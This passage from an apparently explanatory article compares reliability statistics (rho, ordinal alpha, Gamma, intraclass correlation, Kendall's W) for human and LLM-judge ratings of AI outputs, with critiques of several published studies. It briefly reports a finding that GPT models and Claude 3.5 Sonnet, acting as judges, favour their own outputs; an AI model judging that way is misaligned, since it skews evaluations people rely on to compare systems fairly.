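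This hardly matters for the six outputs. Ties reduce the full sum from 17.5 to 16.5, so the shortcut gives 0.90 instead of 0.89. But the loss grows roughly with the cube of the size of the tied group. Suppose two raters score ten outputs, each gives nine of them a 5 and one a 4, and they pick different outputs for the 4. The full sum is 82.5 and the actual one is 22.5. The shortcut gives 0.70, which looks like good evidence that the raters rank the outputs similarly, but the correct rho is −0.11.

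Code that breaks ties by position can do even worse. A plain sort gives tied outputs distinct ranks in the order they appear in the file, which is the same for both raters. The same ten outputs then give a rho of 0.99 if the two that received a 4 come first in the file, and 0.02 if they come last. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* discloses that it let the sort order separate ties for a different ranking measure, and notes that one model's questionnaire profile had five values tied at 6.00. It used average ranks for rho. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether LLM judges favour their own outputs, reports a "tie-corrected" Spearman correlation, which usually means Pearson's formula on average ranks.

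### More than two raters

Rho compares two sets of scores, so a panel of three has three rhos and a panel of ten has 45. The usual summary is their mean, which for the six outputs is 0.93. It should come with the range, here 0.89 to 1.00, because one rater who orders the outputs differently can drag down several pairs at once. The pairs share raters, so 45 rhos from ten people are nowhere near 45 independent pieces of evidence. (Kendall's W, a single coefficient for the whole panel, is a rescaled mean of the rhos when there are no ties.)

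*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) has an appendix table that more studies should copy. Three annotators scored 209 recordings of an automated customer-support agent from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and the table lists every pairwise rho beside each rater's mean score. For the sound quality of interruptions, the three rhos are 0.13, 0.20 and 0.41, with a mean of 0.25. The second and third raters agreed most on order (0.41), even though their mean scores, 2.24 and 3.92, were further apart than any other pair's on any of the eight qualities. Neither the mean rho nor the average score would have shown this.

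Rho is undefined for a rater who gives every output the same score, because the ranks don't vary and the formula divides by zero. When Sayyad and colleagues split the recordings into groups of about ten, the automatic judge gave every recording in some groups the same score, so their table has a dash for those groups. Leaving such pairs out of a panel's mean is reasonable, but it can overstate the panel's agreement. If B gave all six outputs a 4, the only pair left would be A and C, and the mean rho would rise from 0.93 to 1.00.

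### Where rho and ordinal alpha part

Both statistics work on ranks, but rho ranks each rater's scores separately, while ordinal alpha in effect ranks all the scores in one pool. Strictness therefore lowers a rater's ranks in the pool but not in that rater's own list.

The last section mentioned that the two nearly coincide for two raters without ties. Each rank from 1 to $n$ then occurs twice in the pool, and the distance between two ranks in the pool is proportional to the difference between them. Putting this into the formula for alpha gives

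$$\alpha = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{2n}$$

With 30 outputs and a rho of 0.60, alpha is 0.607. The 0.007 difference comes from alpha's correction for drawing without replacement, and it shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows.

So any sizeable gap between rho and ordinal alpha for two raters must come from leniency or ties. The six outputs show the effect of leniency.

| Pair | Same score | Rho | Ordinal alpha |
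|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 of 6 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B and C | 2 of 6 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| A and C | 0 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Raters A and C have the highest rho of any pair, 1.00, and the lowest alpha, 0.65. They give tied scores to the same items, so C's extra strictness accounts for the whole difference.

Ties can make rho and ordinal alpha differ even when neither rater is stricter. Suppose one rater gives four outputs the scores 1, 1, 5 and 5, and another gives them 2, 2, 4 and 4. Both average 3, and rho is 1.00, but ordinal alpha is 0.65 because one rater uses the ends of the scale and the other stays near the middle. The raters couldn't differ in this way if they had to rank the outputs without ties.

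The gap between rho and alpha can be much larger on real data. For audio clarity, Sayyad and colleagues found pairwise rhos of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.54 among their three raters, but an ordinal alpha of 0.03. One rater's average score was 3.66, while the other two averaged 4.56 and 4.78. At first sight, this fits the pattern Amidei and colleagues describe, in which judges differ in strictness but rank items in broadly the same order.

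However, this agreement depended on 57 of the 209 recordings, which the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by adding noise. Without them, the mean rho fell from 0.47 to 0.07. The raters could all hear that the damaged clips were worse, but they barely agreed on how to rank the 152 natural conversations, which had an average score of 4.59 out of 5. Rho, like alpha, depends on how much the items differ, so a figure that includes deliberately bad outputs is not a reliable measure of whether raters can rank ordinary ones.

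### Tau-b and Gamma

Two other coefficients for order appear in AI papers, and both work by comparing pairs of outputs. A pair is concordant if both raters prefer the same output and discordant if they prefer opposite ones. If either rater gives the two outputs the same score, the pair is tied. With $P$ concordant pairs and $Q$ discordant ones, Goodman and Kruskal's Gamma is

$$\gamma = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

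Gamma therefore ignores every tied pair. Kendall's tau-b has the same numerator but keeps some of the ties in the denominator:

$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T_x)(P+Q+T_y)}}$$

Here $T_x$ is the number of pairs that only the first rater tied, and $T_y$ is the number that only the second rater tied. A pair that only one rater tied lowers tau-b, as it lowers rho. A pair that both raters tied has no effect on tau-b.

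The six outputs make 15 pairs. A and B order 11 of them the same way and none in opposite ways. Of the remaining four, A ties two and B ties the other two. Tau-b is 11/13, or 0.85, compared with a rho of 0.89. Tau-b is usually smaller than rho, so a tau from one paper isn't comparable with a rho from another. Tau-b is easier to interpret because it comes from counting pairs, but on most rating data the choice between them matters little.

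The choice of Gamma matters a great deal. It is 1.00 for all three pairs of A, B and C, so it does not reflect the difference that appears in both rho and tau-b. Gamma behaves more extremely on a pass or fail scale, as two invented cases with ten outputs show.

| Case | Same verdict | Rho | Tau-b | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strict rater fails six outputs, and a lenient one fails only one of those six | 5 of 10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
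| Each rater fails one output, but not the same one | 8 of 10 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −1.00 |

Ten outputs make 45 pairs. Gamma uses four of them in the strict-and-lenient case and one in the other case. On a binary scale, the condition for a perfect score is very weak. Gamma equals 1.00 whenever one rater passes every output the other passes and the two share at least one pass and one fail.

Gamma leaves out tied pairs. This is reasonable when the scale is coarse and the raters are careful, because someone who gives two outputs a 4 might well prefer one of them but have no way to show it. It is harder to defend when most pairs are tied, because gamma then describes a small and unrepresentative set of pairs.

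### The three case studies

Amidei and colleagues support their argument by comparing Gamma with Fleiss' kappa on three datasets. They chose Gamma because their data had many ties, and they acknowledge that it tends to be higher than other correlation coefficients. Fleiss' kappa is a chance-corrected measure for several raters that, like nominal alpha, counts only exact matches as agreement.

The pilot study used ten questions from SQuAD, a public dataset of questions about short texts, and seven judges, three of them native speakers of English. The judges scored each question's pertinence from 0 to 3 and gave yes-or-no ratings of its grammaticality, comprehensibility and fluency. On fluency, the native speakers had a kappa below 0.4 and a Gamma of 1.00, while the non-native speakers had a Gamma of 0.27. The paper suggests that the native speakers have different but firm ideas of fluency,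 and notes that one of them never rated a question higher than the other two did.

That may be true, but with a binary scale and ten questions, a strict judge and two more lenient ones would get a Gamma of 1.00 even if they gave different verdicts on half the questions. According to the paper, the pilot is meant to make the problem visible, and the other datasets are for statistical conclusions.

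**Flickr-8k** is much larger, with 5,822 sentences. Three experts scored each sentence from 1 to 4 for how accurately it described an image. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, and the mean pairwise Gamma was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second systematically gave higher scores than the first, and the third higher than the second. This is the best evidence in the paper, because such a consistent difference in strictness over thousands of sentences is unlikely to be due to chance.

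However, the choice of coefficients exaggerates the gap. With four possible scores, each judge has to tie at least a quarter of all pairs of sentences, and Gamma is higher because it leaves out every tied pair. Kappa is lower because it gives no credit for near misses, which are most of the disagreements that a steady difference in strictness produces on a short scale.

For the six outputs, Fleiss' kappa for A, B and C is 0.11 and their mean Gamma is 1.00, a gap of 0.89. Ordinal alpha and mean rho, which both use the order of the scores and take some account of ties, are 0.75 and 0.93, a gap of 0.18. Raising C's scores by a point would lift alpha to 0.88 and leave rho unchanged, so C's strictness accounts for most of the remaining gap. The effect that Amidei and colleagues describe is real in this table, but about four fifths of the gap between kappa and Gamma would come from something else.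 The proportion could be quite different for Flickr-8k. Their paper reports neither ordinal alpha nor rho for it, though both could be computed from the public ratings.

**QG-STEC** comes from a competition between four systems that generate questions. Six judges worked in pairs on batches of 7 to 158 questions, scoring relevance, question type, fluency, ambiguity and variety on scales of two to four points. Kappa was again low, and the average Gamma was large for all but one pair of judges. The exception was the first and third judges, who had a Gamma of −1.00 on question type, which has only two possible scores. A footnote calls this a perfect but negative correlation and remarks that using its absolute value would raise that pair's average to 0.72.

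This can't be right as a measure of reliability, because when two judges order the questions in opposite ways, their scores cancel out in the average. If one judge had read the scale backwards, it would be legitimate to reverse that judge's scores, but someone would have to check first. On a two-point scale, the more likely explanation is the one in the table above, where each judge marks down a different question or two and everything else is a tie.

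QG-STEC also shows a limit of the argument about strictness, because different pairs of judges scored different batches. A strict pair could distort the comparison between systems, as rater C would have done in a panel that split the work. A high correlation within the pair would not reveal this.

The paper makes better use of correlation on this dataset when it looks for individual judges who don't fit. On variety, the first and fifth judges each had a high Gamma with the second and third judges but a low one with the fourth and sixth. The paper concludes that researchers should be careful with the variety scores from the fourth and sixth judges. A researcher could run the same check on a panel of four or five people before averaging their scores, and rho would work better for this than Gamma.

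These points don't undermine the recommendation to report a correlation beside an agreement coefficient, but they do mean that the two should be comparable. Ordinal alpha with the mean and range of the pairwise rhos is a much fairer combination than Fleiss' kappa with Gamma.

### Short scales and the temptation to pool

A scale with few points produces so many ties that researchers sometimes don't compute rho for each criterion separately. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) presents POLLUX, a benchmark for Russian text generated by language models. Experts scored 11,500 responses on criteria drawn from a list of 66, nearly all on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, with two to five experts for each judgement. The researchers used rho to test how well LLM judges reproduced the experts' scores. They calculated it for each model that wrote the responses and for each type of task,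 but not for each criterion, because single criteria had small samples and too many tied ranks.

In their data, the experts' average score on the criterion about excessive repetition was 1.99 out of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Almost every response ties with almost every other, so a rho for this criterion would depend on the handful of responses that got less than full marks.

Pooling the criteria solves the problem of ties but changes what rho measures. The average score was 1.99 for avoiding repetition and 0.09 for showing initiative. A judge that gave every response a 2 for avoiding repetition and a 0 for showing initiative would put most of those scores in the right order without telling any two responses apart. The last section showed the same effect on alpha, using two raters who scored four outputs on fluency and coverage. Their rho is zero on each quality but 0.80 when the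 two are pooled.

GPT-4o, the best LLM judge in POLLUX, had an average rho of 0.67 with the experts on tasks and criteria that the researchers had held back from training their own judges. Some of that correlation must come from knowing which criteria usually get high scores. Ranking the responses within each criterion before pooling would remove that part, though criteria on which nearly all responses tie would still contribute very little.

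Another way to reduce ties is to use finer scores. Averaging three experts' scores on a scale of 0 to 2 gives seven possible values instead of three. Martynov and colleagues also trained versions of their judges that could give decimal scores, expecting them to match the averaged ratings more closely. These versions did slightly worse, with a rho of 0.59 instead of 0.63 for the larger model and 0.60 instead of 0.62 for the smaller one. Splitting a tie helps only if the extra digits carry information about which output is better.

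## The case for modelling each rater

A rho of 1.00 beside an ordinal alpha of 0.65, as for raters A and C, suggests that one rater is stricter, but not which one or by how much. Researchers who hold what Stemler calls the measurement view prefer to estimate strictness directly. They object that any single coefficient mixes differences in output quality, differences in rater leniency, and leftover scatter, which call for different responses.

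### Splitting a score into parts

The usual model takes the score that rater $j$ gives to item $i$ as a sum:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $s_i$ is how far item $i$ lies above or below it, $r_j$ is the leniency of rater $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the residual. This model adds a rater term to the one Hughes uses to explain interval alpha. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard version, in which $s_i$, $r_j$ and $e_{ij}$ are independent draws from normal distributions with variances $\sigma_s^2$, $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, so the variance of a score is the sum of the three.

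Three mean squares give estimates of the variances. With $n$ items and $k$ raters, the first is $k$ times the variance of the items' averages, and the second is $n$ times the variance of the raters' averages. The third measures the variation left in the cells after subtracting the item and rater effects. For the six outputs and three raters, they are 3.66, 1.56 and 0.089. Their expected values are $k\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2$, $n\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. Setting the mean squares equal to these and solving gives variances of 1.19 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 0.09 for the residual. So an estimated 78% of the variance comes from the outputs, 16% from leniency and 6% from everything else.

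The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a ratio of these variances, and its two main forms differ only in whether leniency counts as error:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

For the six outputs, the two ICCs are 0.78 and 0.93, close to the ordinal alpha of 0.75 and the mean rho of 0.93. The match isn't exact, because a constant gap between raters doesn't lower the consistency ICC, but a difference in how widely they spread their scores does. The two raters who scored 1, 1, 5, 5 and 2, 2, 4, 4 had a rho of 1.00 but a consistency ICC of 0.80.

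Three panels with invented variances show what a single coefficient can hide.

| Panel | Quality | Leniency | Residual | Agreement ICC | Consistency ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Uneven | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Scattered, similar outputs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The scattered and uneven panels have the same agreement ICC but need different fixes. Subtracting each rater's mean would fix most of the uneven panel's problem. It would fix almost none of the scattered panel's problem, because that panel needs a clearer rubric or more raters. The last panel has the same raters as the scattered one, but its ICC is a third as large because the outputs are more alike. Alpha and rho also fall when outputs are more alike.

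The residual still mixes careless mistakes with real differences in taste. When each rater scores each item only once, no calculation can separate the two, so someone has to collect repeat ratings or examine the items where raters disagree.

### Which form to report

In *Intraclass correlations* (1979), Shrout and Fleiss gave guidelines for choosing among six forms of the intraclass correlation (ICC). The choice has confused researchers ever since, partly because some forms measure the reliability of one rater's scores and others that of a panel's average. Cronbach's alpha, for example, is the consistency form for a panel's average, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out. James notes that NLP papers report ICCs less often than papers in medicine and psychology do.

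*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) gives the simplest advice, which is to compute all the single-rater forms of the coefficient and compare them. Near-equal values indicate that the raters share a standard. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, some raters are stricter than others, and researchers should report both values.

Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, recommend the agreement form for comparisons with a fixed standard and the consistency form for relative ones. But if the panel splits the work, part of the leniency returns as error even in a ranking, and they give a formula for how much. For the average of $k$ raters per item, the error in a ranking is

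$$q\,\sigma_r^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

where $q$ measures how little the raters overlap between items. It is 0 if everyone scores everything and $1/k$ if no two items share a rater. If three raters drawn at random from a pool of six score each item, $q$ is about 1/6. With the uneven panel's variances, the reliability of a ranking based on three-rater averages is 0.97 when the same three people score everything, 0.89 with three drawn from six, and 0.82 with no overlap. A consistency ICC from a fully shared sample would therefore be too optimistic for a study that later divides the items among its raters.

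### An ordinal version

The sum above assumes that scores are equally spaced, which may not be true of a 1 to 5 rating. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* cites a survey in which 31 of 38 text generation papers that used Likert scales made this assumption, and one of them gave a reason for it.

Averaging can reverse a rater's preference, as *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows. Suppose a rater uses a three-point scale on which 1 means unusable, 2 acceptable and 3 slightly better than acceptable, and values those outputs at 0, 3 and 4. The first system always gets a 2. The second gets a 3 on 60% of outputs and a 1 on the rest. The second system has the higher average score, 2.2 against 2.0, but the rater values its outputs at 2.4 on average and the first system's at 3. Standardising each rater's scores (z-scoring) doesn't help, because it shifts and stretches the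 scale without changing the relative size of its steps.

An ordinal mixed model replaces the assumption of equal steps with an estimate. It supposes that a rater has a continuous impression of each output and reports the category into which the impression falls. The boundaries between categories are thresholds $\tau_c$, and a five-point scale has four of them. In the probit version,

$$P(Y_{ij} \le c) = \Phi(\tau_c - s_i - r_j)$$

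where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The logit version uses a logistic curve instead and usually gives much the same answer. "Mixed" means that the model treats raters and items as random draws from larger populations, while any difference between systems is a fixed quantity to estimate.

With thresholds of −1.5, −0.7, 0.3 and 1.4, a rater of average leniency gives an output of quality 0.8 a 4 or 5 with probability $1-\Phi(0.3-0.8)$, or 69%. For a rater whose leniency is −1, the probability is 31%. The thresholds are unevenly spaced, so a 2 covers a narrower range of quality than a 4. The residual variance on this hidden scale is set to 1 by convention, so the agreement ICC becomes $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2+1)$. Because all raters share the thresholds, the model can represent a strict rater but not one who avoids both ends of the scale.

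Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that treating ordinal ratings as interval data can produce false alarms, missed effects and reversed differences between groups. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data*, fitted ordinal models to existing ratings of generated text, used the estimates to simulate experiments comparing two systems, and counted how often ordinal and interval models detected a real difference. The ordinal model did so more often in every setting, and with 50 items per system it detected differences about as often as the interval model did with 100.

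That is a large saving, though the simulation favours the ordinal model because an ordinal model generated the data. The designs also need more raters than they seem to, because each simulated rater saw only 25 items. Collecting three ratings for each of 100 items per system would take 24 people, far more than a panel of three.

With real ratings, the choice between a linear and an ordinal model sometimes makes little difference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used linear regression to test whether LLM judges favour their own outputs. They included a term for each judge's general leniency so that a judge who is generous to everyone doesn't appear biased. When they switched to ordered logistic models, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own outputs.

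Spiliopoulou and colleagues tracked leniency only for the LLM judges, though. They averaged the scores of the three people who rated each output, and the human raters' alpha averaged 0.28 across the six qualities.

### What changes when the analysis tracks raters

Leaving raters out of a model makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose three raters score the same 50 outputs from one system, with the uneven panel's variances. The variance of the system's average score over $N$ items and $K$ raters is

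$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}$$

which gives a standard error of 0.36 points. An analysis that treats the 150 scores as coming from 150 different people divides the leniency variance by 150 instead of 3 and gets 0.12. Adding outputs barely helps, because with 5,000 of them the true standard error would still be 0.34. If the same raters also score a competing system, their leniency cancels out of the comparison, but any taste they have for one system's style does not. Howcroft and Rieser's models include a term for this.

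Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on real ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using three datasets that record who gave each rating. In DICES, all 123 raters judged the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations. In the Stanford toxicity dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social-media comments in batches of 20. In D3code, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness.

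The researchers simulated new studies by resampling items and raters with replacement, in three ways:

- **Whole panel:** draw one set of raters and use their scores on every item.
- **Per item:** draw raters separately for each item, which loses track of anyone's habits across items.
- **Batch:** draw a set of raters for each batch and use their scores throughout it.

Each simulation compared two artificial "models" with a reference set of human ratings. One model was a fresh sample of human ratings, and the other was a similar sample with a fraction of the ratings changed at random. The unchanged sample is better by construction, so a good test should detect the difference. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each of many budgets, from 100 to 50,000 ratings, and looked for the smallest budget with a p-value below 0.05. These are the results with 30% of the ratings changed, for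 accuracy (based on each item's most common label) and mean absolute error (based on the whole distribution of labels).

| Dataset and measure | Per-item draws | Draws that track raters |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.019 | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.045 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.020 | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item, p = 0.032 |
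| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings, 1 per item, p = 0.035 | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item, p = 0.009 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 ratings, 9 per item, p = 0.011 | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item, p = 0.034 |

Tracking raters raised the p-value for a given number of ratings or increased the number of ratings needed to reach significance. The effect was stronger when the difference was subtler. With 20% of the ratings changed, accuracy on DICES reached significance at 25,000 ratings with per-item draws, but did not reach it with whole-panel draws at any budget up to 50,000.

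For DICES, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. Among the options tested, 100 was the best way to divide 1,000 ratings, which would cover only ten conversations, but it is not a minimum for a valid study. The result also doesn't hold for every measure. On the toxicity data, one rating per item was best for accuracy even when the analysis tracked raters. The simulated models and the reference also have separately drawn raters, so leniency doesn't cancel as it would if one panel scored both systems.

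Pandita and colleagues also reduced DICES to five raters and found that the p-values followed much the same pattern as those for the toxicity data. Five raters is closer to a typical small study, but resampling five people gives only a rough idea of how five others would have scored.

### Three raters are too few to estimate leniency variance

The main objection to using these models in small studies is that a few raters give an imprecise estimate of the leniency variance, however many items they score. In the calculation for the six outputs, the rater mean square has $k-1$ degrees of freedom, or two with three raters. The leniency variance is estimated at 0.24, with a 95% chi-squared interval from about 0.06 to 10. If the other two variances are held at their estimates, the agreement ICC ranges from 0.10 to 0.89 across that interval.

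Better interval methods don't remove the problem. Mondal and colleagues simulated seven ways of computing an interval for the agreement ICC, with two to eight raters and 20 to 100 items. When the true ICC was 0.7 and leniency varied at least as much as the residual, every method's intervals averaged at least 0.2 wide. Some simpler methods gave intervals that were too narrow, and with two raters, the intervals from four of these methods could contain the true value less than 70% of the time. Mondal and colleagues instead recommend the generalized confidence interval and a modified large-sample method when raters might differ substantially in leniency.

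One reply is to treat the raters as fixed, meaning that the model estimates a separate leniency for each person and makes no claim about a wider population. This works well for comparing systems. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, addresses the same problem in ecology, where a study may cover only a few sites. In his simulations, having fewer than five groups made the variance between groups hard to estimate but had little influence on the estimates of main interest. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random*, also warn that the variance estimate can be imprecise with two to eight groups.

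Treating raters as fixed limits the conclusion to those raters. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that a reliability study should almost never do this, because its purpose is to find out whether other people would give similar scores. They point out that even a convenience sample stands in for a larger pool. A researcher can reasonably treat raters as fixed when comparing two systems, but shouldn't then describe the result as evidence about raters in general.

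Another reply is to use a Bayesian model with an informative prior that makes huge differences in leniency unlikely. On a 1 to 5 scale, a standard deviation of three points between trained raters is not credible, and excluding it narrows the interval a lot. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2020) tested this in *Comparing Hyperprior Distributions to Estimate Variance Components for Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, with 30 simulated subjects and two, three or five raters. A prior that favours small values (a half-t distribution) did better than one that treats all values up to a maximum as equally likely, but adding a few raters helped more than changing the prior. With so few raters, the prior largely determines the answer, so a paper should state which prior it used and whether another reasonable choice changes the result.

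The simplest reply is to report each rater's mean score. For the six outputs the means are 3.83, 3.50 and 2.83, which shows that C is the strict rater and by how much. This requires no assumption about other raters and works even for a panel of two. If the raters scored different items, though, a low mean could reflect weak outputs as easily as a strict rater, so the means are comparable only if the researcher assigned items at random or fits a model that adjusts for differences between items.

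## Same scores or same order: studies that report both

Raters' mean scores show who is strict, but strictness matters only for some conclusions. Krippendorff disagrees with Amidei and colleagues about which statistic suits ratings in general, but a study's purpose usually settles the choice. A simple test is to imagine that one rater had scored everything a point lower. If the conclusion would change, the study needs raters who give the same scores, and ordinal alpha is the statistic to look at. Otherwise, it may be enough for raters to put the items in the same order.

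| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 80% of replies scored 4 or higher | Same scores, at least around the pass mark |
| 2% of replies are unsafe | Same verdicts |
| Replies average 4.2 out of 5 | Same scores |
| Raters can divide the remaining items among themselves | Same scores |
| System X beats system Y, and the same people rated both | Mostly the same order |
| This reply is the best of four | Same order |

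Alpha is an imperfect guide to pass rates because it covers the whole scale, while a pass mark uses only one boundary. If raters disagree on whether a bad reply deserves a 1 or a 2, alpha falls but the pass rate doesn't change. Reporting how often two raters put an output on the same side of the mark is therefore useful.

Two raters can put replies in the same order and still disagree about which system has the higher average. Suppose system X produces two replies, and both raters give each of them a 3. System Y's two replies get 2 and 5 from the first rater, and 1 and 4 from the second. The raters order the four replies identically, so rho is 1.00. But Y has the higher average from the first rater, 3.5 to 3, while X has the higher average from the second, 3 to 2.5. Computing each rater's average for each system shows directly whether the raters pick the same winner.

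### When alpha and rho nearly match

In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, a study at Amazon, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) collected over 13,000 survey comments about work and split them into 70 groups by business line. A Claude model summarised each group as three themes, each with a name, a description and a representative quotation. People and five LLM judges then rated how well these parts fitted together on a scale from 1 to 3. Deciding whether to trust a particular summary requires the right score for it, so this use calls for agreement.

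| Judge compared with people | Same score | Cohen's kappa | Nominal alpha | Ordinal alpha | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 79% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Titan Express | 78% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Nova Pro | 76% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Bedemariam and colleagues note that rho is mostly higher than kappa, and suggest that people and models rank the summaries similarly even when their ratings differ. The ordinal alphas don't support this, because they are within 0.03 of rho for every judge. The gap between kappa and rho therefore comes almost entirely from the fact that kappa gives no credit for near misses. The judges matched the people's scores about as well as they matched their order, which was moderately well. The closeness of alpha and rho also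 suggests that no judge was much more generous than the people overall, although the researchers mention cases in which a model gave full marks despite a mismatch that a person had noticed.

The table probably swaps the nominal alphas of Titan Express and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two raters, nominal alpha can exceed kappa only through its small-sample correction, which is below 0.01 for 70 items. Titan Express therefore can't have a kappa of 0.35 and a nominal alpha of 0.41 on the same ratings. Exchanging the two models' nominal alphas would remove the inconsistency.

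Bedemariam and colleagues also describe rho as a test of whether raters scored enough items. Spearman's rho can't show that. The description fits a different statistic, also called rho, from David Williamson Shaffer, whom they cite. That statistic estimates the risk that a good kappa on a small sample would not hold for the full set of items. But the values of 0.50 to 0.63 in the table are clearly correlations.

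### When the choice of statistic changes the ranking of judges

The two statistics diverge in *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal question answering at Bloomberg. Six LLM judges rated how relevant a passage was to a legal query on a scale from 1 to 4, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are more useful for understanding the statistics than for choosing a judge today.

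| Judge | Same score | Alpha | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 26% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40% | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Mistral | 42% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Prometheus2-8x7B | 40% | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Prometheus2-7B | 30% | 0.06 | 0.42 |

LLaMA2-70B ranks second of six by rho but fifth by alpha. It put the passages in nearly the same order as people did but gave the same score only about a quarter of the time, as random scoring would if both sides used all four scores equally often. Prometheus2-8x7B has a higher alpha than LLaMA2-70B but a lower rho.

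Skewed ratings can't be the main reason for this reversal, although Pradhan and colleagues mainly blame them for alpha's behaviour and prefer Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that corrects for chance differently. With linear weights, AC2 is also lower for LLaMA2-70B (0.26) than for Prometheus2-8x7B (0.36), and with quadratic weights the two are almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.46. The likelier explanation is that LLaMA2-70B used the scale differently from people, by scoring more strictly or generously, or using some scores less often.

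LLaMA2-70B would be the better choice for sorting search results, and Prometheus2-8x7B for counting how many passages score at least 3. But LLaMA2-70B's problem is easier to fix. With a modest set of human ratings, a team could learn what each of its four scores corresponds to on the human scale and relabel them, which might bring alpha up towards rho. Relabeling can't do much for Prometheus2-8x7B, because it ranks passages less accurately.

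The paper doesn't state how many people supplied the human ratings, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap between rhos of 0.68 and 0.53 would remain with other raters. The choice of statistic didn't affect Bloomberg's decision, because GPT-4o was the best judge on all seven in the study.

The company used GPT-4o to compare two question-answering systems on 117 queries. One of the systems used GPT-4 to write its answers, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT models favour their own outputs. A high rho for search relevance does not rule out this bias, because the passages in that test were legal documents, not model-written answers.

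### Kendall's W and its floor

Researchers sometimes defend ratings with low alphas by pointing to the order of the scores. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents G-Defense, a system that splits a news claim into smaller claims, judges whether the whole claim is true and explains why. Five English-speaking adults rated explanations from G-Defense and several other methods for 30 randomly chosen claims, scoring each explanation from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for misleadingness, 0.13 for soundness, 0.12 for readability and 0.10 for informativeness.

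Wang and colleagues respond that people judging explanations may use different but internally consistent scales, and that alpha can therefore understate how similarly they rank the methods. They report Kendall's W, which measures how well a whole panel agrees on order. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, which they call moderate to strong agreement.

W starts from the sum of the ranks that each item received. If the raters share an order, some items collect high ranks from everyone and others collect low ones, so the sums are far apart. If they don't, high and low ranks cancel and the sums are similar. With $k$ raters, $n$ items and no ties, let $d_{ij}$ be the difference between the rank that rater $j$ gave item $i$ and the average rank. Then

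$$W = \frac{S}{k^2 V}, \qquad S = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j d_{ij}\Big)^2, \qquad V = \frac{n^3-n}{12}$$

$V$ is the sum of squared deviations for a single ranking, and $k^2V$ is the largest value that $S$ can take, which happens when all raters give the same ranking. Multiplying out the square in $S$ gives one product for every pair of raters, including each rater paired with themselves:

$$S = \sum_j \sum_i d_{ij}^2 + \sum_{j \neq l} \sum_i d_{ij} d_{il} = kV + k(k-1)\,\bar\rho\, V$$

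The second step works because the sum of $d_{ij}d_{il}$ over the items, divided by $V$, is Spearman's rho for raters $j$ and $l$. Here $\bar\rho$ is the mean of all the pairwise rhos. Dividing by $k^2V$ gives

$$W = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho}{k}$$

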